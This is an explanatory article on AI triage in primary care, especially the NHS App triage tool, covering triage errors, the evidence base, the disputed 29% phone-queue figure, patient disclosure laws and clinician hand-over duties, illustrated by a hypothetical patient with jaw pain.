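# AI triage in health services: telling patients, and handing over to clinicians

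## What triage is and what AI systems do in it

Triage is the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. *AI Triage in Primary Care* (Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the systematic assessment of urgency and risk to determine the level, timing and pathway of care. Diagnosis comes later, so a nurse triaging a caller only needs to judge how long the problem can safely wait and who should look at it. Emergency departments have long triaged patients, and general practices in England now triage much of their demand too, partly because so many patients write in instead of phoning. Practices received about 2.7 million online requests in October 2023 and 8.3 million in October 2025.

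Software has begun to do part of triage. An AI triage system uses machine learning or a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) to judge how urgent a patient's problem is or where the patient should go. Debates about these systems often concern two duties, telling patients that AI is involved and passing them to a human clinician when the case calls for one. How much each duty has to achieve depends on what the software does and whether anyone checks its output before the patient acts on it.

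### Two ways to be wrong

Triage assigns each patient a disposition: emergency department, same-day appointment, routine appointment, pharmacy or self-care. Under-triage means giving a patient a less urgent disposition than the condition needs, and over-triage means giving a more urgent one. Under-triage can kill patients, while over-triage mostly wastes time and beds. But a service that sends everyone to hospital soon leaves no room there for the patients who need it.

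Accuracy, the share of patients who get the right disposition, treats these two errors as equal. Suppose that 1,000 people ask for a same-day appointment and that 100 of them need emergency care. (The proportion is roughly realistic. In Visiba's *AI enabled triage at the front door of primary care*, the company, which sells triage software, rated 10.1% of 336 same-day requests as needing assessment within an hour.) Two invented systems triage all 1,000:

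| | Emergencies caught | Emergencies missed (under-triage) | Others rated correctly | Others sent as emergencies (over-triage) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 70 | 30 | 880 | 20 | 95% |
| System B | 95 | 5 | 855 | 45 | 95% |

Both systems are right about 950 people, but System A misses six times as many emergencies as the other. A program that sent nobody to emergency care would still be 90% accurate, and its accuracy would rise if emergencies were rarer, reaching 99% with 10 emergencies in 1,000 patients.

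An overall figure should therefore be accompanied by the number of emergencies missed. The preprint *Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence vs General Practitioners Decision-Making in Same-Day Appointments Triage* reports both. It compared Visiba's software with the ratings of general practitioners (GPs) for 649 patients who asked for same-day appointments in the first half of 2024. Software and GPs agreed on urgency, on an eight-level scale, in 83.7% of cases, with a kappa of 0.69 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). More usefully, the GPs did not reclassify as an emergency any patient the software had rated non-urgent. This is only partly reassuring, because a GP's rating doesn't show what later happened to the patient, and the sample was small. Even if the software had rated all 649 patients non-urgent, zero misses would be statistically compatible with a true rate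 of nearly one in 200. It rated only some of them non-urgent, so the true rate could be higher.

### A hard case

In a hypothetical difficult case, a 61-year-old woman with diabetes opens her practice's app and types that she has felt sick and tired since the morning, her jaw aches, and she thinks the problem is her stomach.

She may well be right. Nausea and tiredness usually pass, and a jaw can ache because of a tooth. But someone having a heart attack could send the same message. Pain from the heart can spread to the jaw, and some heart attacks cause no chest pain, which happens more often in women and people with diabetes. Advising her to visit a pharmacy would be serious under-triage if the trouble is her heart. If it is her stomach, sending an ambulance would be over-triage, and a service that did this for every report of nausea and fatigue would soon run out of ambulances.

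Her message never mentions her chest, so it lacks the obvious red flag, a symptom or fact that calls for urgent assessment whatever else the assessor knows. She also gives her own explanation, which could lead the assessor to think about digestion. And she leaves out her diabetes, the fact that should lead the assessor to treat her case as urgent. The University of Oxford describes current same-day triage as relying almost entirely on the symptoms patients report in the moment, while their conditions, medicines and past admissions stay in the medical record. It gave this description when announcing a trial of a system meant to close that gap.

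### Question trees, risk scores and conversations

The oldest kind of triage software is the fixed question tree. NHS 111, England's phone and online service for urgent problems, runs on one. Clinicians write the questions in advance, each answer determines the next question, and each branch ends in a disposition. The same answers always lead to the same disposition, so a safety reviewer can trace any path through the tree. Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues (2026), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation*, note that such systems may over-triage as a precaution when information is limited. For the woman with the jaw ache, much depends on her first answer. If "stomach" leads to a branch with no questions about the heart, the rest of that branch will not correct the omission.

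Machine-learning scores come mostly from hospitals. Developers take the records and outcomes of past emergency patients and fit a model that turns a new patient's data into a probability, for example of needing intensive care. Alamoudi and colleagues report that AI triage typically achieves an area under the curve of 0.82 to 0.94 in controlled evaluations, most of which were retrospective, used written cases or took place in hospitals. A value of 0.9 means that, given a random patient who needed urgent care and a random patient who did not, the model scores the first higher nine times out of ten. Because this measures only ranking, the hospital must still choose the score above which it treats someone as urgent, and that choice determines how many emergencies it misses, as with Systems A and B. These results are also harder to apply to an app, because a nurse in an emergency department has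 usually measured the patient's pulse and blood pressure before the model runs, while nobody has taken any measurements from the woman at home.

A language model can take her message as she wrote it and compose its next question from it. It might connect the jaw with the nausea and ask about breathlessness or diabetes, or it might go along with her theory and discuss indigestion. The questions aren't scripted, so clinicians can't inspect them beforehand, and developers have to rely on testing samples of conversations. Many people already use such models outside any health service. The Week's *How AI could change your trip to the doctors* reported that almost three in ten Britons get health advice from AI chatbots, and that in the United States OpenAI was rolling out ChatGPT Health, which can draw on a user's medical records.

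Product labels do not reliably show which of these a practice has bought. Slides from BCS (2024), the professional body for computing, describe Rapid Health's triage software as a structured, rule-based algorithm with no machine learning. But NHS England's *AI in General Practice* (2025), a survey of the South East region, lists Rapid Health among suppliers of AI-enabled triage. Other products mix machine learning with clinical rules. The survey counted AI triage and routing in 136 of the region's roughly 650 practices by mid-2025. This count is probably too low, because it relies on suppliers' own reports, and several known suppliers either did not answer or reported no sites.

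### Who makes the decision

Health services can use the same software in very different ways. In the most cautious arrangement, a clinician reviews every case before the recommendation takes effect. If the system wrongly rates the woman's message as a stomach upset, a GP still reads the message, and the error reaches her only if the GP accepts the rating.

Other services have the system select cases for human attention. The system can move some cases up the queue. PATCHS AI, a tool for online consultations, flags possible emergencies to patients and staff and is intended to assist human judgement, according to the research protocol *Evaluating the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Triage in Online Consultations* (2024). A system can also settle the cases it classifies as straightforward and pass on only the rest. That is a much bigger step, because clinicians then never see the cases it got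 wrong without signalling uncertainty, which are likely to include the woman's.

At the far end of the range, the system decides alone. In October 2024 Management in Practice, a magazine for practice managers, reported an evaluation of Rapid Health's Smart Triage at a practice in Surrey, where the software allocated 91% of appointments without any staff or clinical intervention. Across the whole caseload this was selection, since people handled the other 9%, but the software alone decided the 91%. Shaw and colleagues write that final decisions in AI-enabled NHS triage remain subject to human review and that fully automated triage is not widespread. The Surrey figure does not fit easily with that account unless Smart Triage is excluded for being rule-based. That distinction would hardly matter to a patient who received the wrong appointment.

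### The NHS App tool

The largest planned deployment in England is a tool in the NHS App, the health service's app for patients. Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* calls it "My NHS GP". In July 2026 NHS England announced in *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times and improve care* that the tool would reach more than 200,000 patients within 12 months and all users of the app by April 2028. Patients can still contact their practice by the usual routes.

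The NHS App's AI triage tool asks patients about their problem and adapts later questions to their replies. According to HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits*, it may ask for more detail or photos, then summarises the symptoms to help clinicians with diagnosis and prioritisation. A clinician reviews the summary, and the patient hears about next steps by phone or text message. Patients may be directed to a GP appointment, a pharmacy, A&E (the emergency department), a community service or self-care. The first 200,000 patients are in London, according to HTN. The announcement does not specify the kind of model, and a fixed decision tree can also adapt its questions to replies.

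It is also unclear how long clinicians will keep reviewing every case. UKNIP's *Health Secretary Defends NHS AI Triage Rollout to 200000 Patients* reported that they review all of the tool's advice during the trial and can override it. In its announcement, NHS England describes the tool more loosely, as one that either directs patients "to the most appropriate service" or gives clinicians the information they need to prioritise care. The first of these could describe a system that decides alone. The announcement does not commit NHS England to having clinicians review every case after April 2028.

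The case for the rollout relies heavily on a 29% reduction in the number of people queuing on the phone, which NHS England reported at Wealden Ridge Medical Partnership, a Sussex practice with 23,000 patients. The newsletter Trust the Evidence tried to trace the figure. Its *The Miracle Statistic Revisited* (2026) reports that a preprint on the Sussex pilot included interviews and data on patient satisfaction and how often the software agreed with GPs, but no data on phone queues. NHS England's press office eventually said the 29% came from an internal evaluation. Analysts compared monthly averages from the practice's phone system for December 2024 to April 2025, before the tool was introduced, with those for December 2025 to April 2026, after it was introduced, according to the method quoted in Trust the Evidence's *Statistics, claims and AI* (2026). NHS England had not released the evaluation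 when the newsletter formally requested it on 30 August 2026.

A before-and-after comparison at a single practice cannot separate the tool's effect from that of other changes during the year, such as staffing or the number of appointments. Wealden Ridge may not be typical either. Pulse's *‘GP in your pocket’ AI function necessary to meet patient demand* reported that NHS England was piloting the function with "a couple of GP practices" that were already buying AI triage. NHS England has not published how many patients used the tool or whether demand simply moved online, as Pulse pointed out in July. A move online is plausible, since *Online Consultations in English General Practice*, an independent analysis of public data from about 6,000 practices, found that the 8am phone rush eases but total morning demand rises where practices adopt digital triage. In LBC's *AI triage tool unveiled as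 part of NHS app*, James Murray, the health secretary, described the result as a cut of about a third in the volume of calls, although the figure measured the length of the queue.

Even if the 29% figure had no flaws, it would measure queues rather than safety. The tool would have shortened the phone queue at Wealden Ridge by one person even if it had sent the woman with the jaw ache to a pharmacy.

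### Evaluations under way

There is little evidence on safety at first contact. Alamoudi and colleagues sorted the 22 studies in a review of AI-supported triage by setting. Nineteen used real patient data from emergency departments or hospitals. The other three concerned primary care and relied on written cases or interviews, so none of the 22 tested AI triage on real patients in routine general practice. The preprint on Visiba's software, which was not among the 22, is an exception, but a single study of 649 patients adds only a little to the evidence.

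A team from the University of Oxford and RAND Europe, a research institute, is evaluating AI triage at first contact with the NHS and expects to finish by the end of January 2027. Shaw and colleagues, who wrote the protocol, also describe the evidence at first contact as limited, especially in primary care. They give this as a reason for the evaluation, and it is not yet a finding. The methods are mainly literature review, interviews and workshops, which are better suited to studying how practices use these tools than to measuring how many emergencies the tools miss. The team also plans to produce a framework that local services could use to monitor safety themselves.

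The Oxford trial that adds medical histories to triage is a separate project. It tests Visiba's software from March 2026 to August 2027 at Wealden Ridge, the same practice as the NHS App pilot. In the trial, the clinical team would see the woman's diabetes next to her message. The university lists the outcomes as waiting times, continuity of care, value for money, and the experience of patients and staff. The trial will end after the 12 months that NHS England has allowed for reaching the first 200,000 patients.

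## Telling patients that AI is involved

The woman with the aching jaw may not know whether a nurse or a program wrote the question she sees in the practice's app. People who favour disclosure think the practice should tell her, but "disclosure" covers four messages with different purposes: a notice that AI is involved, an explanation of what the system does with her answers and what it cannot take into account, a request for her consent to be assessed by the system, and directions for reaching a human being.

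### Four messages to one patient

The practice could word the messages like this:

| Message | What the woman would read |
|---|---|
| Notice | "An AI system is asking these questions. You are not chatting with a member of staff." |
| Explanation | "The system uses your answers to suggest how soon someone should see you. It cannot see your medical record, so please mention any long-term conditions. A GP will read your answers before we decide." |
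| Consent | "May the AI system assess your problem? If you would rather it didn't, our receptionist will take your details and you will not wait any longer." |
| Directions | "To talk to a person, ring the practice on this number. If you have chest pain or trouble breathing, ring 999 now." |

Only the explanation is likely to prompt her to mention her diabetes, because she can learn from it what information the system lacks. The explanation also has to be true of the product being used. In the Oxford trial at Wealden Ridge, the clinical team sees the patient's history, so the explanation's second sentence would need rewriting there. Its third sentence would be false wherever software decides alone.

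An explanation can also come after the decision and address the patient's own case: "We suggested a pharmacy because you reported nausea and no chest pain." If nobody asked her about chest pain, she could spot the mistake. A general description of how the software works would not help her do that.

A patient's consent to AI triage means little unless she has an equally good alternative. If the alternative is the 8am phone queue, most people will press "yes" whatever they think of AI. The directions don't mention AI, and they would be just as useful to someone answering a fixed question tree.

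### What the law requires

Some of these messages are legally required. Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2026. The GDPR, the EU data protection law that the UK has kept in amended form, contains older duties to inform people about automated decisions. California and Texas each have two relevant statutes: California's AB 3030 (in force since January 2025) and AB 489 (January 2026), and Texas's SB 1188 (September 2025) and HB 149 (January 2026).

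| Law | Who must act | What the patient must learn | When | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50(1) | The provider: the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name | That she is interacting with an AI system | By the first interaction | No duty where this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed person |
| GDPR, Articles 13 to 15 | The organisation in control of the data, such as a practice | That a decision is automated, the logic involved and the likely consequences | When it collects her data, and on request | Firm duty only for significant decisions made solely by automated means |
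| California AB 3030 | Health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices | That generative AI produced the message, and how to contact a human | At the start of a letter or email; throughout an online chat | Exempts messages that a licensed provider has read and reviewed, and administrative messages |
| California AB 489 | Developers and deployers of AI | Nothing specific: the law bans wording which implies that a licensed professional is giving the advice | At all times | No duty to mention AI |
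| Texas HB 149 | The provider of the health service or treatment | That she is interacting with an AI system | By the date of first service; in an emergency, as soon as reasonably possible | No exemption for obvious cases |
| Texas SB 1188 | Practitioners who use AI for diagnostic purposes | That they use it | No time set | Other uses fall outside it |

Article 50(1) binds the company behind the software rather than the practice, and it applies only where the software deals with the patient directly. It covers an app that questions her but not a program that reorders the practice's inbox without her knowledge, although that program could delay her care just as much. The exemption for obvious cases also suits health care poorly, because the Act judges what is obvious from the viewpoint of a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", and a sick patient may not be any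 of these.

Other articles of the AI Act will apply to some hidden systems once its rules on high-risk AI take effect. Under Article 26(11), organisations that use certain listed systems to make or help make decisions about people will have to tell those people. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of such a system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. The list includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". It is doubtful whether that phrase covers an app for ordinary GP requests, since most users have no emergency, although the app is partly meant to identify those who do.

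The GDPR's duties on automated decisions apply when software alone makes a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect, whether or not the software counts as AI. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities give decisions that affect access to health services as an example. These duties could therefore apply to products such as Rapid Health's, which may contain no machine learning and so could fall outside a law about AI notices.

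Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice make these duties more demanding. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the court treated a credit score itself as an automated decision because the lender relied heavily on it. A GP who accepts nearly every rating from a triage system could be in a similar position. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that providing a formula is not enough. British courts can take account of both rulings but need not follow them.

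The GDPR also has the only consent rule among the six laws. An organisation that lets software alone make a significant decision from health data generally needs the patient's explicit consent or a legal basis in substantial public interest. If a clinician is meaningfully involved in the decision, this rule does not apply, and health services can usually process the data without asking for consent.

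AB 3030 is the only one of the six that requires telling patients how to reach a human, but it exempts reviewed messages from both this requirement and the AI notice. If a licensed clinician reads and approves an AI-written reply to the woman, the clinic can send it under its own name without mentioning AI. The exemption makes sense if review turns the message into the clinician's own advice, and it gives clinics a reason to have someone check. But it makes the patient's right to know depend on how carefully a busy clinician reads the message, which she has no way to find out.

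It isn't clear whether AB 3030's exemption for administrative messages covers a message offering a patient an appointment on Thursday. The message looks like scheduling, but choosing Thursday over today is a judgement about urgency. The law also covers only generative AI, so it doesn't apply to a risk score that ranks patients without writing to them.

California's AB 489 bars AI developers and deployers from using terms, in advertising or in the product itself, that suggest the advice comes from a licensed human. The law doesn't apply in England, but if the NHS App tool were offered in California, a name like "My NHS GP" might break it.

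The Texas rule on timing suits planned treatment better than triage. HB 149 lets a provider give its notice later in an emergency, but triage is meant to establish whether the case is an emergency. A clinic that wants to be safe will therefore tell everyone at the start, which is easy in an app. SB 1188 may not apply to triage, because it covers AI used for diagnostic purposes, such as recommending a diagnosis or treatment from the patient's record, and triage comes before diagnosis.

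### Britain's National Commission

Britain has no statute that specifically requires health services to disclose their use of AI. In September 2025 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, set up an independent commission to advise on the rules for AI in health care. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its report, *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework*, on 10 September. Of its 44 recommendations, numbers 35 to 44 concern trust, transparency and predictability, according to Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare*. The rest cover regulation over a product's lifetime and who is responsible for what.

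The main change for patients is a "new expectation to be informed", as MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the press release that accompanied the report, puts it. Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up* reported it as a possible right to know when AI is involved and how the service uses it. A legal right might give a patient who wasn't told a claim of her own, while an expectation would more likely give regulators a standard to hold the practice to.

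The MHRA describes the approach to keeping patients informed as proportionate. Some limit is sensible, because patients would soon stop reading the announcements if practices had to announce every program that uses machine learning, including spell checkers. Telling patients about AI triage should be a high priority, because triage affects how soon they get care and they may never see the reasoning.

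The Commission also wants the public to be able to look up the safety record of a specific AI-enabled device, including adverse incidents. Its model is the MHRA's interactive Drug Analysis Profiles, which list suspected side effects reported for each medicine. According to Mondaq's summary, Recommendation 37 is that the MHRA should make public safety information clear and suited to what the public needs. But the woman would need to know a triage product's name to look it up. None of the six laws above requires a notice to include the name, although adding it would take a few words.

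The MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) records that the government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026. Acceptance did not create a duty to tell patients anything. *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026), by the law firm Burges Salmon, notes that the response makes no immediate legal changes. The response lists "strengthening transparency and public confidence" as one of ten priorities for the next year. *AI In Healthcare* (2026), by the law firm Gowling WLG, also says the details of the framework are still being developed. The NHS App tool may well reach its first 200,000 patients before any new rule on notices takes effect.

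### The argument for telling patients

The usual argument for disclosure has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Patients want to know when AI is involved in their care.
2. A patient who knows can correct the system, refuse it or look for help elsewhere.
3. Therefore health services should tell patients.

The conclusion also depends on telling patients not doing more harm than good. If a notice made patients ignore sound advice or hide important facts, a service could accept both premises and still hesitate to tell them.

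Honesty is another reason to tell patients, and it doesn't depend on consequences. If the woman believes she is typing to a nurse and the practice lets her go on believing it, the practice deceives her, even if her care is the same. This is a strong reason for a notice and for a ban like AB 489's, but it doesn't settle how much the practice should explain or whether it must offer an alternative.

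### Do patients want to know?

The Commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people, and a wish to be told about AI use came up repeatedly. The Health Foundation, a charity and the Commission's research partner, surveyed 8,000 members of the public between July and October 2025 and found a strong preference for being told when AI is in use, especially where the risks are higher. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* quotes the Commission as describing people's support for AI as "conditional, rather than automatic".

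In December 2025 the Health Foundation and Ipsos asked 2,214 UK adults how acceptable they found various uses of AI in the NHS, with and without human oversight. The respondents came from a panel that Ipsos recruits by randomly sampling addresses. They rated administrative tasks the most acceptable, while triage and prioritisation were consistently among the least acceptable uses. Removing human oversight lowered acceptance of every use, most of all for the riskier clinical ones.

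In March 2026 the charity National Voices held three online workshops with 26 people: 11 aged 16 to 25, nine unpaid carers and six people with a learning disability. The cases they discussed included an AI system for triage and booking. Participants wanted clear information in plain language, the ability to speak to a person, and a way to opt out. These requests covered all four messages, and a bare notice would have met only a small part of them.

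These findings make the first premise fairly secure, with two qualifications. First, survey respondents give up nothing by saying they want more information, and most British research on attitudes to AI in health care has used hypothetical cases. Second, patients may want other things more than they want to know about AI. The MHRA reports that participants put accuracy first in workshops that the Health Foundation and Ipsos held with 78 people in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York. Presumably few of them would accept less accurate detection of heart attacks in exchange for being properly told that AI is involved.

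People also skip information that they say they want. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020), in *The biggest lie on the Internet*, asked 543 students to join an invented social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed clauses in the terms of service that let the network share their data with employers and a security agency and required their first-born child as payment. This suggests that patients would miss a notice if a practice put it behind a link or in a registration form, and HB 149 allows a link. The study doesn't show that they would miss a one-line notice, which is much easier to read than a privacy policy.

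### What can a patient do with the knowledge?

The second premise is weaker than it looks, because telling the woman that AI is involved doesn't give her what she needs to take any of the actions the premise mentions. To correct the system, she has to know what it got wrong or left out. To refuse it, she needs another way to get an assessment. To look for help elsewhere, she needs to know where to go and how soon.

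Knowing that AI was involved can still help a patient afterwards. If the system sends her to a pharmacy and she later has a heart attack, she or her family will want to find out why. Lawyers, medical defence organisations and regulators said in March 2026 that patients may not know AI influenced their care, and that complex systems make the cause of an injury hard to establish. They were speaking at a meeting on liability that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research institute, hosted for the Commission. A notice that names the product and stays in her record would help even if she never read it at the time. It would also help her report the problem. MHRA's *What the National Commission’s recommendations mean for you* (2026) promises patients stronger opportunities to raise concerns, but these are hard to use if patients don't know about the software.

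### What a label does to trust

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on labelling medical advice. In two preregistered studies with 2,280 participants in total, people read scenarios in which a patient asked for medical advice online and received an answer. The researchers varied only the label, which attributed the same answers to a human physician, to AI, or to a physician working with AI.

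Participants rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when the label mentioned AI, and they were less willing to follow it. Adding a physician to the label did not remove this effect, so telling patients that "a clinician reviews every case" may not reassure them. However, participants were judging advice about someone else's invented problem, and the willingness they reported on a rating scale may not predict what an ill person does.

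Cavalier, Goldstein, Ravitsky and colleagues (2025) found a much milder effect in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*. In their survey, 1,455 members of a patient advisory group at Duke Health, a hospital system in North Carolina, responded. The survey presented replies to three kinds of message: a request for a repeat prescription, a question about a side effect and a question about a possible cancer on a scan. Either AI or a human had drafted each reply, and the survey varied whether respondents saw a statement naming the author.

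On a five-point scale, respondents were 0.30 points more satisfied with the AI drafts than with the human ones, and they felt more cared for. Telling them that AI was the author lowered satisfaction by less, 0.13 points compared with naming a human and 0.09 compared with naming nobody. More than three-quarters were satisfied whatever they were told about authorship. People who join a hospital's advisory group probably trust it more than most, and a reply from one's own clinic comes in a friendlier setting than anonymous advice online.

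A safety reviewer would sometimes want patients to trust advice less, because a patient who doubts a wrong answer may save her own life. But participants in Reis and colleagues' experiment trusted identical advice less because of its label, so their lower trust had nothing to do with the quality of the advice.

Suppose a notice leads one patient in 20 to disregard the system's advice, whether or not it is right. System B, from the invented example earlier, sends 95 of 100 emergencies to emergency care and misses five. On average, 4.75 of the 95 would now stay at home, and 0.25 of the five missed patients would now seek emergency care. This indiscriminate doubt would do 19 times as much harm as good among the emergencies. The one in 20 is made up, but the ratio depends only on how often the system is right.

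A practice should therefore want its patients to doubt the system when they have good reason to. "It cannot see your medical record" gives the woman such a reason, and "if you have trouble breathing, ring 999 whatever the system advises" makes clear when to overrule it. Both experiments compared labels and did not test wording of this kind, so their results apply more to notices than to good explanations.

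Keeping quiet about the AI to preserve trust would also be risky. The woman may learn about it later from a newspaper or a complaint, and would then have reason to distrust the practice as well as the software. Young people in the National Voices workshops raised the undisclosed use of AI as a concern in itself.

### What patients hold back

Patients could be less likely to reveal sensitive information, including a history of substance abuse, if they knew that AI was processing their consultation, according to a University of Edinburgh study reported by Eastern Eye. For triage, this may be a more serious problem than lower satisfaction, because the system often has only what the patient types. Cocaine can cause a heart attack in a young person with no other obvious risk, so a man of 30 who reports chest pain but doesn't mention using cocaine may be triaged as less urgent than he is.

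Telling patients that AI is involved could also make them more willing to disclose information. In *It's only a computer* (Lucas, Gratch, King and colleagues, 2014), an animated character on a screen interviewed people about their health. Some participants believed that the character was automated, and others believed that a person was operating it. Those who believed it was automated reported less fear of disclosing things about themselves, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose.

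The two findings can be reconciled, though this explanation is a guess. In an ordinary consultation, the patient already has a human listener, and AI adds a record of what was said and perhaps a company that holds it. In an automated interview, the machine replaces the human listener, which removes some of the embarrassment. A triage app resembles the automated interview while the patient is typing, but a GP may read the answers afterwards, and the answers may stay on file. Patients' candour may therefore depend on what they believe happens to their answers. If so, patients should be told who will read their answers and where they go, since a notice that mentions only AI might lead them to assume the worst.

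The studies by Reis, Cavalier and Lucas and their colleagues did not involve patients seeking triage for their own problems, so applying their results to the woman and her app takes some guesswork. A practice could settle much of this uncertainty by running its own experiment. It could randomly show some patients a plain notice and others a notice with an explanation and directions, then compare how many mention conditions already in their records, how many abandon the form and how many follow the advice. All the patients would know about the AI, which avoids the ethical problem of deceiving a control group.

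### When a notice replaces a person

Some critics are less worried about how the notice affects patients than about what the service may stop doing because of it. Once the app has said it is an AI and shown a phone number, a practice can treat a patient who carries on as having chosen to, and if she comes to harm, it can point out that she could have rung. But a phone number does little good if nobody answers, and AB 3030, the strictest of the laws on this point, requires clear instructions for contacting a human but sets no limit on how long the human may take to respond.

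This is a practical concern in England, where for many patients the alternative to the NHS App tool is the telephone. The tool could shorten the phone queue, which would help everyone who prefers to call, but a practice could also use it as a reason to put fewer people on the phones. Phone access would then get worse while the wording on the screen stayed the same. Unpaid carers in the National Voices workshops warned of such a two-tier system and wanted other routes kept open for people with complex needs or little access to technology.

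A service can check for this by counting how many patients who follow the directions reach a person, and how long it takes them. The woman with the aching jaw also needs to be told which symptoms mean she should ring 999, so that she can get help without relying on the practice. Directions leave it to patients to recognise that they need a clinician. She may never ask for one, because she thinks the problem is her stomach, so the system or the practice would have to identify the need.

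## What a duty to hand over to a clinician requires

Calls for "human oversight" of AI triage can refer to any of four duties. A clinician might have to review every case before the system's recommendation takes effect. A patient might have a right to a clinician on request. Certain cases might have to go to a clinician whatever the system recommends. Or a named person might have to supervise the service as a whole, without seeing each patient. These duties would have very different effects for the woman with the aching jaw, who doesn't know she needs help.

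### Four duties and one patient

Suppose the system has rated her message as a stomach upset and is about to suggest a pharmacy. If a clinician has to review every case, a GP reads her message before that advice reaches her. She doesn't have to ask for help, and the system doesn't have to flag her case, but the GP has to spot the problem. A GP who opens her record, sees the diabetes and thinks about the jaw will send an ambulance, but one with 60 more messages to read may see "stomach upset" at the top and approve the advice. The GP also has to read the message soon, because a blocked artery goes on killing heart muscle while she waits.

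Like the instructions for reaching a human that California's AB 3030 requires, a right to a clinician on request would help the woman only if she used it. Such a right does help other people, like a man who has had a heart attack before and recognises the feeling, or someone whose problem doesn't fit the app's questions. It also favours patients confident enough to insist.

Mandatory referral would protect her if the people who wrote the list had thought of patients like her. A rule that sends everyone with chest pain to a clinician would miss her, but a rule for jaw pain in people over 50 would catch her. So would a rule for nausea in people with diabetes, provided the system had asked about diabetes or could see her record. The list could also include every case the system is uncertain about, but that would help only if the system were uncertain about hers.

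A named supervisor would probably never see her message, but could have tested the system on invented patients like her before the practice switched it on. If she came to harm, the supervisor could look for similar cases and change the questions. A GP who sees only a share of the messages could easily miss the pattern. The change may come too late for her, but it would help the next patient.

Review, request and referral all bring a patient's case to a clinician, but supervision doesn't. Most existing law relevant to AI triage requires only supervision or the means to supervise.

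### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it), disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

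None of this requires a practice to hand a patient over to a clinician. A practice could give one trained GP the power to override any rating, have that GP check a sample each week, and argue that it complied. A regulator might disagree, because Article 14 requires oversight to match the system's risks and autonomy, but it sets no minimum number of cases to review.

The Act does require human checks on individual outputs in another field, remote biometric identification. When a system that picks faces out of a crowd, for example, reports a match, Article 14(5) generally forbids anyone to act on it until two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not cover triage, but a similar duty can arise from the provider's instructions, because Article 26 obliges organisations to follow them. If the manual requires a clinician to review every case, a practice that skips the review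 breaks the law. The provider therefore strongly influences how much review the law requires.

All this applies only to high-risk systems, and a triage system can be high-risk in two ways. Point 5(d) of the Act's Annex III lists emergency patient triage, which may not cover an app for ordinary GP requests. But the Act also treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an independent assessment before sale. EU device rules require this assessment for most software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, so the app could well be high-risk.

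A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a bigger change, which would move medical devices to a part of the Act under which most high-risk requirements, including Article 14, would no longer apply to them directly. If the EU's legislators adopt it, Article 14 could stop applying to the app, but it would presumably still apply to emergency triage through Annex III.

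The AI Act does not bind a practice in England, and British device rules are also looser for software. HTN reports that the National Commission found manufacturers self-declare many AI-enabled products as Class I, the lowest risk class. The same app could therefore count as high-risk in Ireland and low-risk in England. The Commission suggested that some of these products may need more than self-registration before use.

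### A human on request, after the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the article with looser rules but kept the right to human intervention and tighter limits on decisions that use health data.

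This duty to provide a human on request fits triage badly. The patient must first get a decision and then object to it, which the woman would not do. The human does not have to be a clinician. The GDPR also generally gives organisations up to a month to answer people who use their rights, which is reasonable for a refused loan but far too long for a heart attack.

Article 22 may matter more for the pressure it puts on services that claim a clinician reviews cases. The *SCHUFA* ruling on credit scores rested partly on the worry that people would otherwise lack legal protection when one organisation scores them and another formally decides.

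If GPs approve ratings after a few seconds, a court might apply the same reasoning to triage, and the practice would then have to offer human intervention. A high rate of agreement wouldn't prove that GPs approve ratings without checking them, since the ratings may be right. Better evidence would be how long they spend on each case, whether they open the record, and whether they have the authority and time to change the rating.

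### Therapy in Illinois and safety standards in the NHS

Illinois has gone much further, though for therapy rather than triage. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025, forbids AI to make independent therapeutic decisions or conduct therapeutic communication with clients. A licensed professional must review and approve any treatment plan or therapeutic recommendation that AI generates. A clinic that let a triage system question patients about panic attacks might break this law, because therapeutic communication includes written exchanges in a clinical setting that are meant to diagnose or address mental health concerns. The law doesn't require anyone to provide a therapist, so some people who would have used the AI may end up with neither.

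In England, two legally binding standards apply to health software, whether or not it uses AI. DCB0129 covers manufacturers, and DCB0160 covers the organisations that deploy their products. Both require a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with training in risk management, and a log of the ways the software could harm patients. For each hazard, the organisation must record how it will reduce the risk.

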